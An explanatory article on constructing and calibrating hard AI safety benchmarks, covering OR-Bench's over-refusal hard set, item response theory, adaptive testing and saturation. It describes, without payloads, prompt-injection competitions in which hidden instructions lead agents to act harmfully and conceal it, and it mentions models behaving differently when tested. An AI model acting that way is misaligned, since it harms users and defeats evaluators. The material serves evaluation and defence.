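Most of OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts were easy. Llama-3-70b refused 2.2% of them, and the newest version of GPT-3.5 refused 0.9%. Cui and colleagues therefore built a harder set, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, by sampling 1,000 prompts from those that at least three large models had refused.

Keeping only the prompts a model fails is a quick way to build a harder test, but it can go wrong because a model's responses vary from run to run. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 equally easy prompts 10% of the time, at random. One run gives about 100 failures. If the team makes those prompts its hard tier, they will be no harder than the rest, and the model will pass about 90 of them on a rerun. A team that had updated the model in between might well attribute the improvement to the update.

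Repeated sampling fixes most of this. A more realistic pool might contain 950 of those easy prompts and 50 hard ones that the model fails 90% of the time. If the team keeps every prompt the model fails in a single run, it keeps about 140, 95 of them easy, and the model passes 64% of the 140 on a rerun. If the team instead runs every prompt five times and keeps those the model fails at least four times, it keeps about 46, nearly all of them hard, and the model passes only about 11% on a rerun. The team should then score the model on new runs, not the ones it used to select the prompts.

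A model's response to the same dangerous request can vary from run to run. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, released data on this in December 2026, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported it in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models, which worked as agents in a sealed-off test environment. The most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, went along with 44.2% of the requests on an average run and helped at least once with 68.3% of them. If every request had the same 44.2% chance of success on each run, the second figure would have been about 95%. Some requests were therefore harder for this model to refuse than others, but a single run would still have missed about a third of those it sometimes helped with.

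OR-Bench-Hard-1K has the opposite problem, a bias against the models used to filter its prompts. Cui and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's responses nearly repeatable, so these models mostly refuse the same prompts again.

| Model | Named as a filter model? | Refusals, all 80,000 | Refusals, hard set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-3-opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama-2-70b | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
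| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Yes | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude-3-haiku | No | 20.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |

On the full set, the oldest GPT-3.5 refused almost four times as many harmless prompts as Claude-3-opus. On the hard set, Claude-3-opus looks far worse. (Cui and colleagues scored the two sets by different methods, but the methods agreed closely for both models.)

The rule for choosing prompts explains a lot of this. A prompt needed three refusals to enter the hard set, and some of the filter models hardly ever refuse, so the set consists mostly of prompts that the frequent refusers rejected. Cui and colleagues say that the hard set amplifies the results and that the full set is closer to normal use.

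The standard remedy is to filter with models that the team won't rank afterwards, but the figures for Claude-3-haiku suggest that this may not be enough. Cui and colleagues don't name it as a filter model, yet it refused even more of the hard set than Claude-3-opus did, probably in part because the two are closely related. It would be safer to filter with models from developers whose models won't be ranked, and to publish results on an unfiltered sample alongside those on the hard set.

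Another remedy is to write prompts without looking at model responses. For one of its datasets, Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, had its testers write 91.5% of the prompts without targeting any particular model. Someone who had written none of the prompts and had seen no model responses then selected which to use. This is fairer, but it loses the main advantage of adversarial collection, which is knowing in advance that the prompts are hard.

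### Competitions that supply attacks

For safeguard tests, the hardest items are attacks that have already worked. Gray Swan, a security company, collects them through public competitions with prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

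Dziemian and colleagues then made a benchmark from the successful attacks. They sampled up to nine for each pair of model and scenario, which gave 2,679 attacks, and kept most of them private. The cap prevents a few easily attacked models from supplying nearly all the attacks. But each model in the competition is still tested on attacks that were chosen because they had beaten it. No attacks were chosen this way for models released later, so those models will tend to look a little stronger than they are.

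The choice of model to attack also matters. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, helped analyse a Gray Swan competition and found that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A team that wants attacks that stay useful should therefore collect them against the most robust model it can get. Because the attacks were collected against that model, its own score on the resulting test needs a warning or should be left out of the ranking.

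Gray Swan now does this on a large scale. As of early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The company has run 19 public challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and over $1 million in prizes. These challenges supply the attacks, and the company tests each new model on private benchmarks. Its prompt-injection benchmark has reached version 2.0.

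The newest challenge ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Gray Swan counts 4,508 participants, who made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only about a quarter of the participants broke a model. Across the 24 ranked models, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Both rates are less reassuring than they look, because attackers can keep trying. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Nemotron within six attempts and GPT-6.1 Terra within about 230. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

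A competition's break rates also give only a rough ranking of models that are close together. In the prompt-injection competition, participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order, which helps but doesn't make everyone try equally hard on every model. A private benchmark that sends the same attacks to each model removes this problem, but its attacks can't adapt to the model.

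### Adding attacks to ordinary requests

A team can also take requests that models already handle well and disguise them. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests, including versions of OR-Bench and FORTRESS, with the company's own adversarial test, which checks whether a model still refuses when someone applies common attack techniques.

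The index uses harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. Its score combines the refusal rate on the harmful ones with the rate of helpful answers on the harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. A buyer who mostly wants a useful assistant might choose a different weighting.

Artificial Analysis limited this first version to harms that almost everyone condemns. It left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also makes the plain requests easier, since models tend to refuse blatant requests more readily than subtle ones. Much of the difficulty then has to come from the attacks. Tong and colleagues found that well-known attack templates can make an item harder for one model and easier for another. The adversarial test may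 therefore partly measure which templates a developer has trained its model to recognise.

For the index, Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, where filters may be running, but tests open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because a determined user of an open-weight model can leave the classifiers out. However, a gap between the two groups may come from the filters rather than the models.

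### Hard items and bad items

A model may fail an item because the item is hard, because the designers mislabeled it, because the request is ambiguous, or because the judge misread the response. Any method that selects items because models fail them will collect bad items along with good ones.

OR-Bench used a vote by three models to screen out harmful prompts. When Cui and colleagues compared the vote with expert labels, they found that it had passed 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. Since under a tenth of the generated prompts were harmful to begin with, they estimate that only 1.8% of the prompts that passed were harmful. But models refuse harmful prompts more often, so filtering for refusals raises that share. If the filter kept 90% of the mislabelled prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, a quarter of the hard set would be mislabelled, and a model would lose points for correctly refusing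 those prompts.

Those two percentages are invented, and the real hard set probably contains far fewer harmful prompts than they imply. Llama-3.1-70B refused 70% of OR-Bench's separate set of harmful prompts but only 3% of the hard set. If plainly harmful prompts made up much more than 4% of the hard set, the model would have refused more of it.

Borderline prompts are harder to rule out. One prompt that OR-Bench counts as harmless asks how to create street art "while avoiding legal consequences". The user may want to know how to get a permit, or how not to get caught. Cui and colleagues tried Claude-3-opus as a voter but dropped it because it labelled so many prompts as harmful. It agreed with Llama-3-70b on only 56% of them. Claude-3-opus later refused 91% of the hard set. So some of those refusals may have reflected disagreement about which prompts are harmful, but the benchmark counts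 them all as errors.

People also disagree more about hard items. In Vidgen and colleagues' project, agreement between annotators fell from 0.82 to 0.55 after the second round. They attribute some of this to a larger share of subtle hostility, which people often dispute. A hard tier needs this kind of material, so deleting every disputed item will remove some of the best ones along with the worst. Vidgen and colleagues instead sent disputed entries to an expert, including about 980 in round 3.

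Wrong labels also limit what top scores can mean. If 8 items in a hard tier of 100 have the wrong label, a model that always does the right thing scores 92. A model that scores 97 must have matched at least five of the wrong labels, perhaps because it had seen the items or makes the same mistakes as the labellers. It makes sense to have someone read the items that every strong model fails before concluding that the tier is hard.

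The judge needs checking as well. In Arena's test, models sometimes began to carry out a dangerous request and then refused, so a judge that read only the final message would have missed the action. Gray Swan and Anthropic found grading problems in one of Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmarks and corrected them before publishing scores for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Gray Swan*, a set of notes on that model.

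More specific scoring rules can help. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues) gives each of its 1,010 expert-written prompts its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions, and Scale AI has a panel of models answer them. In the prompt-injection competition, a program usually checked whether the agent had performed the forbidden action, which is less open to dispute than asking a model whether the response looked harmful.

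### Who can write and check the hard items?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the real limit is people. An item tells the best models apart only if its difficulty is close to their level. Esposito and Zhang write an item's power to do this as

*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the level of the best models and *φ* is a curve that peaks when the two are equal. The last factor, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or models have been able to prepare for the item. As models improve, *c* rises and the old items lose their value, so designers have to keep writing new ones at the new level.

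They then assume that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because the writer must know the subject deeply, understand how models fail and establish a correct answer that other experts may dispute. Few people can do all of this, and hiring thousands of less expert writers mostly produces more easy or medium items.

The evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that supplies experts to AI companies. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium over normal pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that difficult evaluation work is scarce, but showing that costs accelerate as models improve would require data over time. The data also come from a company that sells this kind of labour, and they cover law, medicine, engineering and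 finance, not safety testing in particular.

For safety suites, the shortage of people qualified to write and judge tests probably depends on the kind of test. Almost anyone could write the landlord's advert with an illegal condition in it, and a housing lawyer could check the label in a minute. A test of whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon needs one specialist to write the request and another to judge the answer. Finding new attacks takes a different skill and may be getting more expensive. The prompt-injection competition had a prize pool of $40,000, while Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge on its *Latest News* page in October 2026.

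Automation could relieve the shortage of attackers. OpenAI has trained a model to attack other models, and it succeeds more often than human testers, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026). But someone still has to decide whether a successful attack produced anything dangerous, and in chemistry or biology that takes the same few experts. If a team generates ten times as many hard items without getting more of the experts' time, it can check only a smaller share of them.

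## How is difficulty measured from model responses?

After the invented company's safety team has written and checked 100 new prompts, it still doesn't know which are hard for models or which will distinguish safer models from less safe ones. The team can run the prompts on many models and count the failures, but a prompt's failure count depends on which models were tested, and a model's pass rate depends on which prompts it received. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, largely corrects for the choice of prompts, but not for the choice of models.

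### The two-parameter model

Most recent work on safety benchmarks uses a version of IRT that describes each item with two numbers and each AI model with one:

*P* = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *P* is the probability that a model passes the item, and *θ* is the model's ability, which in a safety suite just means its tendency to give the response that the suite rewards. The item's difficulty, *b*, is on the same scale as ability, and a model whose ability equals *b* passes half the time. The item's discrimination, *a*, controls how quickly the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. The S-shaped curve is *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

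If an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with ability −1 passes it 12% of the time and a model with ability +1 passes it 88% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, the same two models pass 38% and 62% of the time, so a single response is much weaker evidence of which model gave it.

A shared scale also makes the tiers of a suite easier to compare. Between March and June, the invented company's model went from refusing 50% of the harmful prompts in the hard tier to refusing 78%, and from 84% to 96% in the middle tier. If every item has a discrimination of 2 and the items within a tier are equally difficult, the formula gives a similar improvement for both tiers, 0.63 for the hard tier and 0.76 for the middle tier, even though the refusal rate rose by more than twice as many percentage points in the hard tier. With 50 prompts per tier, the difference between 0.63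 and 0.76 is well within chance.

The same calculation for the harmless prompts in the hard tier moves the June version down by 0.77. If the team fitted one scale to all 300 prompts, the two movements would mostly cancel out.

To fit the formula, researchers start from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each item, marking a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. They usually assume that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a program then searches for the item values that make the observed table most probable. An ability of 0 therefore means average for the models in the table, not that a model meets a standard of safety. If most of those models are reckless, a model at +1 may still be reckless.

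The main benefit is that models can take different items and still get comparable scores. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted a simpler version of IRT to responses from 172 models on 22 datasets, including the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. In one experiment, they left a model out of the calibration and scored it on 100 subsets of 100 questions each, half deliberately easy and half deliberately hard. The model's average score varied with the subset and was often far from its score on the whole dataset, while the range of IRT estimates included the whole-dataset value.

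### Why an item fades as models improve

Statisticians measure how much one response narrows down a model's ability with a quantity called Fisher information. In the two-parameter model it is

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

*P*(1 − *P*) is largest when *P* is one half, so an item is most useful for measuring models whose ability matches its difficulty, where the result is hardest to predict.

| Model's ability | Chance of passing (*a* = 2, *b* = 0) | Information (*a* = 2, *b* = 0) | Information (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) |
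| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1.00 unit of information for a model with an ability of 0, but only about 0.07 for a model with an ability of 2. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so to reduce it to 0.3, the team needs about 11 such items for the model at 0 and about 157 for the model at 2.

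The less discriminating item starts with a quarter as much information as the more discriminating one, but yields about 50% more for a model at 2. So a team that keeps only its most discriminating items gets a suite that is very efficient for today's models but quickly becomes less informative as they improve, unless it also includes items well above the current level.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to illustrate how easy items become less informative as a model improves. They simulated a model whose ability rose steadily over 50 stages of training. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard by the end.

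Adding up the information from many items assumes that they are independent, meaning that ability is the only reason results on them are correlated. The forum post *Enough is enough* notes that real benchmarks don't meet this condition, so each extra item adds less information than the formula gives. The related prompts in OR-Bench are probably a good example.

Discrimination can also help identify bad items in a hard tier. If someone has labelled a harmful prompt as harmless, the models that handle such requests best will tend to "fail" it, so the item's estimated discrimination will be low. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the low-discrimination items in their data were mislabelled. A team could therefore have experts check its low-discrimination items first.

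### Too few models to calibrate on

Exam boards can calibrate new questions on many people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) notes that IRT calibration may take several thousand examinees and several months. Language models answer much faster, but their number is limited, and a safety team may have access to only a few dozen.

With so few test-takers, the estimates can become absurd. Suppose the five weakest of ten models fail an item and the five strongest pass it. The steeper the curve, the better it fits this result, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. An eleventh model that broke the pattern would bring it back down. If all ten models pass, the estimated difficulty goes to minus infinity.

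In a benchmark with thousands of items, some will sort a small group of models neatly by chance. A team that picks the items with the highest discrimination will pick these too. Filling a hard tier with every prompt that a model failed on a single run is the same mistake.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues measured how serious this is. Their study is the largest application of IRT to safety benchmarks so far, covering eight benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. They collected one response from each available model to each item and scored it with the benchmark's prescribed judge. They then dropped items that every model passed, every model failed, or that had no valid responses, which left 5,067.

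Researchers tested the stability of the estimates by randomly splitting the models into two halves and fitting each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how discriminating those items were in the second. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination.

The remedy is a *prior*, a starting assumption about which values are plausible. Enough data can override it, but a handful of models can no longer push an estimate to an extreme. With priors on both item parameters, the AdvBench items kept 68% of their discrimination. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the share rose from 38% to 76%. Even with priors, a team should expect its best items to discriminate noticeably less well on new models than the calibration suggests.

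Another option is to assume that all items discriminate equally, which leaves only their difficulties to estimate. Truong and colleagues chose this simpler version, known as the Rasch model, since more complex versions did no better on their data, probably because it covered too few AI models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject it because discrimination varied about tenfold within each of their benchmarks. However, by a common criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily, the Rasch model still does better on seven of the eight benchmarks. It is a reasonable choice for a team with 30 AI models that only wants to sort its items by difficulty. A team that wants to pick out the most informative items also needs to estimate discrimination, which requires more AI models.

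Counting models also overstates how much evidence there is. Of the 192 models in the August study, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and closely related models probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Do safety benchmarks measure one thing?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the calibration to estimate eight abilities, one per benchmark, for each of the 134 models with complete scores. They then applied factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could explain why some scores are correlated. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

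They call the first factor refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, a similar test, with a correlation of 0.89. Both scores correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, the set of supposedly harmless prompts that Cui and colleagues built from model refusals. Models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

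This is hard to reconcile with Al Hasan and Biswas, who found almost no relationship between the two in 21 open-weight models. The August figure comes from more than six times as many models, so it probably describes current models better. But it depends on OR-Bench-Hard, which may be unusually good at detecting strictness because of how its prompts were chosen. A correlation of −0.7 also leaves about half the variation in one score unexplained by the other, so there is still a case for separate scales.

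The second factor, truthfulness, comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should decline. This factor has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). The third, contextual harm, comes from AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a test of health requests.

The third factor is the least convincing. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by a program that looks for matching text, so their scores may correlate partly because of the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two abilities, and they describe the factor names as summaries rather than validated concepts.

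The negative correlation causes problems when the scores are averaged. When the researchers averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, a test of 25 well-chosen items reproduced the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they first reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that a higher score meant a stricter model on all three benchmarks. For the average of all eight benchmarks, this reversal helped more than using any of their item-selection methods instead of picking items at random.

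However, reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard gives a model points for refusing harmless requests. The resulting score precisely measures how strict a model is, but a developer that tried to maximise it would make its model worse.

Calibration can't show that a model with a higher score does less harm once people use it, because it uses only responses to test items. Researchers would have to compare ability estimates with what happens in real use, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that safety evaluation has barely begun this work. Even a well-calibrated item can predict real harm poorly if its judge rewards the wrong thing.

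### How adaptive testing works

An examiner who has just watched a student solve a hard equation doesn't learn much by asking for 7 + 5. Computerised adaptive testing applies this idea by choosing each item in light of the previous responses:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0, the average for the models used in calibration.
2. Choose the unused item that has the most information at the current estimate.
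3. Run the item and score the response.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the responses so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 2. The first has a difficulty of 0 and the model passes, so the ability estimate rises to 0.52. The next has a difficulty of 0.5 and the model fails, so the estimate drops to 0.16. The bell-curve assumption about abilities acts as a prior, without which a single pass would send the estimate to infinity. After ten well-matched items, the standard error is about 0.3.

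That is good enough to place a model roughly, but ten items per model can reliably distinguish two models only if they are more than 0.8 apart. The invented company's June version was 0.6 to 0.8 above the March version on harmful prompts, so a ten-item test could easily have missed the change.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated their method on three quarters of their models and tested it on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items, at 1–3% of the cost of the full benchmarks. The adaptive items also reproduced the model rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

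The advantage of adaptive over random selection shrinks as the test gets longer. With 25 items, adaptive selection had 4–21% less error. With 50, random items estimated the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. On the average of all eight, random selection needed about 55 items to match the adaptive test with 25. A team that can run a few hundred items per model would therefore gain little from adaptive testing, and random selection is much easier to explain to outsiders.

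### When random items do just as well

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues had published a similar study in June 2026, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, with six benchmarks and between 29 and 82 models. They adapted Hofmann and colleagues' method, which had improved the tracking of models during training, in one case with a fiftieth of the items. For each benchmark, they held out ten models and asked how many items an adaptive test needs before its ranking of those ten correlates at 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

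| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items needed for 0.90 | Correlation from the same number of random items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

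Using six items instead of 5,694 makes the test much shorter, but a rank correlation of 0.90 still allows many ranking errors. If ten models each swapped places with a neighbour in the ranking, every position would be wrong, but the correlation would still be 0.94.

Adaptive testing also failed badly on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. Random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive testing reached only 0.82 with 3,000. One likely reason is that holding out ten of the 29 models left only 19 to calibrate more than 11,000 items, although adaptive testing did much better on WMDP with just as few models.

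On HarmBench, Spagliardi and colleagues found no advantage over random selection, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one. The two studies used different models, and one mainly compared rankings while the other mainly compared errors in the estimated score. So the benefit on HarmBench is probably real but small, and it may not matter to someone who only wants a ranking.

Spagliardi and colleagues hoped that variation in discrimination between items would predict where adaptive testing helps, but it did not do so reliably. If a few items discriminate much better than the rest, finding them should help a lot. This fits AIR-Bench, which has a small number of highly discriminating items. It also explains why random selection catches up there, because the remaining items add little once the adaptive test has used those few. But adaptive selection also helped on SimpleSafetyTests, where discrimination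 varies the least. A team would do better to try both methods on the responses it already has than to rely on this rule.

The June study also suggests that IRT can separate models that have nearly reached a benchmark's ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial conversations, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread arises because the IRT curve turns small differences in score near 100% into large differences in ability, without adding any evidence. On 1,000 items, a model that scores 95.7% fails 43 times and one that scores 99.9% fails once, and a plain count shows that difference just as clearly. If one model fails once and another three times, their estimated abilities may look far apart, but the difference could easily be luck.

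What the scale measures also depends on the benchmark. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and Spagliardi and colleagues coded wrong answers as safe. "Safety ability" on WMDP is therefore closer to ignorance of biology, and a model that knows more biology scores lower no matter how well it refuses harmful requests.

Adaptive tests have a practical drawback too: each model gets different items, so readers can't compare responses side by side. Both studies therefore also built short fixed tests. Three 25-item tests, one for each factor in the August study, ranked models at correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random tests of the same length managed 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87. The choice of items thus made a large difference only for truthfulness. (With a similar calibration, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked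 for models that behave differently when they are being tested, and for changes in the model behind a commercial service.)

The savings would matter most for tests in which an agent works for hours or an expert has to read each response. But Spagliardi and colleagues tested only single prompts and leave agents to future work, and the August benchmarks contain no agent tasks either. So the evidence comes mostly from tests that are already the cheapest to run; Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 running 29 models on two whole benchmarks.

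### When new models are unlike the old ones

Both IRT studies chose the held-out models at random, so a typical held-out model had similar ones in the calibration set. But a developer's new release may be safer than any earlier model, or unsafe in a different way, so the calibration set may not contain any similar models.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods, two of them based on IRT, for estimating a model's full score from up to 50 items on each of 19 capability benchmarks. When the new models resembled the old ones, every method that used past results beat a simple average of random items on most benchmarks. Most of these methods lost this advantage when the new models were better than the old ones.

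In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) measured the decline. They used 30 models to select a tenth of the questions in each of seven benchmarks, then predicted other models' full scores.

| Method | Error, similar models | Error, calibrated on the weaker half and tested on the top 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their own method, the best on similar models | 1.9 | 11.4 |
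| IRT-based method | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Average of random questions | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The IRT-based method performed better than the other selection methods, but still worse than a simple average. When Bowyer and colleagues instead held out an entire model family, such as Google's, the errors barely changed. This suggests that the problem was mainly the gap in strength between models rather than the new developer.

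One method from Zhang, Dorner and Hardt beat the simple average in both situations. It takes a model's responses to a random sample of items, predicts the remaining responses from those of older models, and then corrects the total for its prediction errors on the sample. In Bowyer and colleagues' test on stronger models, its error was 3.6, a small improvement over the simple average.

These results are about knowledge and reasoning, where new models are usually better. Safety scores don't rise as predictably, and a new model could be better at resisting blunt requests but easier to fool with disguised ones. An adaptive test is especially likely to miss a change like that, because it skips items whose results look predictable from past models. If a new model has started to fail an "easy" kind of request, the test may never include one. A sensible precaution would be to add a random sample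 of items to every adaptive test and check whether the random and adaptive items give similar estimates.

It also helps to calibrate on the strongest models available. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes predicting model performance from a set of reference models. Removing the stronger reference models hurt the predictions much more than removing the weaker ones. The 192 models in the August study are already a little behind the strongest available, since Anthropic's entries stop at the Claude 4.5 generation and OpenAI's newest is the small GPT-5.4 nano. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results don't show that the same items will remain informative for future models. Item difficulties can also shift over time, so even an unchanged item may need recalibration.

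### Predicting the difficulty of new items

New items have no responses yet, and a team may not want to show them to dozens of outside models to calibrate them, because each run could leak them. Truong and colleagues tried to predict difficulty from the text alone. A language model converts each question, together with a short description of its dataset, into a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear formula, fitted on questions that models have already answered, turns those numbers into a difficulty estimate. On questions left out of the fitting, the predicted difficulties explained models' responses about as well as difficulties estimated from the responses themselves.

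They then reversed the process and trained a small language model to write questions at a requested difficulty. The closer a question's predicted difficulty was to the target, the higher the model's reward during training. To produce each final question, the model writes 64 candidates and the predictor picks the closest match. The average error, on the scale of the ability estimates, was 0.12 for targets used in training and 0.15 for new targets. Without the reward training and the selection among candidates, the error was nearly ten times larger.

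The error of 0.15 is the distance between the target difficulty and the *predicted* difficulty. It would be an excellent result for real difficulty, but the same predictor supplied the reward and chose the winner. The generator may therefore have learned to write questions that the predictor rates at the target difficulty, and models may not find those questions that hard.

In a second check, which used real responses, Truong and colleagues generated two sets of 1,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench and ran them, with the original questions, on 35 models. For the eight models left out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with those estimated from the originals. So the generated questions measure something similar to the originals, although eight models is a very small sample. The result doesn't show that individual questions had the requested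 difficulty.

Some of the generated questions are also odd. One repeatedly asks, in a heavy dialect, for tips on lighting a fire in a shed to prepare for hard times. It isn't obvious that a model should refuse this, but every question counted as an unsafe request under the judge's instructions. Truong and colleagues report that the generator had trouble stopping at the right point and say that human experts need to review what it writes.

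Results from other fields are less encouraging. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that attempts to predict the difficulty of medical exam questions from their text have had limited success. The paper instead uses language models to rate or compare the questions, or has them take the exam and estimates difficulty from their answers and uncertainty. Having models take the exam is promising for safety items because it draws on a model's behaviour as well as the prompt's wording. If a prompt contains a landlord's advert, for example, its wording may reveal the subject but not whether a particular model will notice a problem halfway through the advert.

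Predictions of difficulty can also become outdated. The newest models in Truong and colleagues' data are from 2024, so their predictor estimates how hard a question would have been for models of that period. They suggest, but did not test, that a question may be difficult when models have seen little similar text in training. If so, a new style of question would get easier for later models as similar text entered the training data, but the predictor would still rate it as hard.

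For a safety suite, predicted difficulties are therefore most useful as starting estimates. The team could use them to decide which of its 100 new prompts to try first, run those prompts on a few models it controls that differ widely in safety, and adjust the estimates as responses come in. The team shouldn't assign a prompt to the hard tier based on the prediction alone.

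## When has a test suite stopped telling models apart?

Suppose the invented company uses its new hard tier to compare five leading chatbots a year after finishing it, and their scores run from 96% to 98%. The team has to decide whether the top scorer is really safer than the fifth or whether the suite has become too easy to tell them apart. Calibration explains why the scores bunch up, since an item yields little information about a model that is almost certain to pass it. But it doesn't establish when the whole suite stops being useful for ranking.

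*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, the paper calls the benchmark *stagnated*.

A stagnated benchmark can start telling models apart again. On LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions, the top five models were within 1.1 points of each other, but they scored only about 79%, so a better model could still score well above them. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in conference slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cite the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as a case where stagnation ended after a breakthrough in model design.

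A safety suite could stop telling models apart for reasons unrelated to their ability. Suppose five companies all let their chatbots answer a kind of borderline request that the suite's designers want refused. The scores might then bunch at 80%, and harder items wouldn't spread them out. The designers would first have to settle whether chatbots should refuse those requests.

### A formula for saturation

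Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the scores of the best model, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, and divide the gap by its standard error, which is roughly how far luck would move it:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m*]

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

Here *m* is the size of the test. If the gap is small compared with its standard error, *R* is near 0 and *S* is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when *S* is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

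The obvious value for *m* is the number of items, *n*, but by default they use its square root. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because their standard errors are tiny. For the five chatbots, with 400 items, this choice decides the verdict:

| | *m* = √400 = 20 (default) | *m* = 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
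| Gap between first and fifth | 2 points | 2 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 5.4 points | 1.2 points |
| *R* | 0.37 | 1.66 |
| *S* | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Saturation | High | Low |

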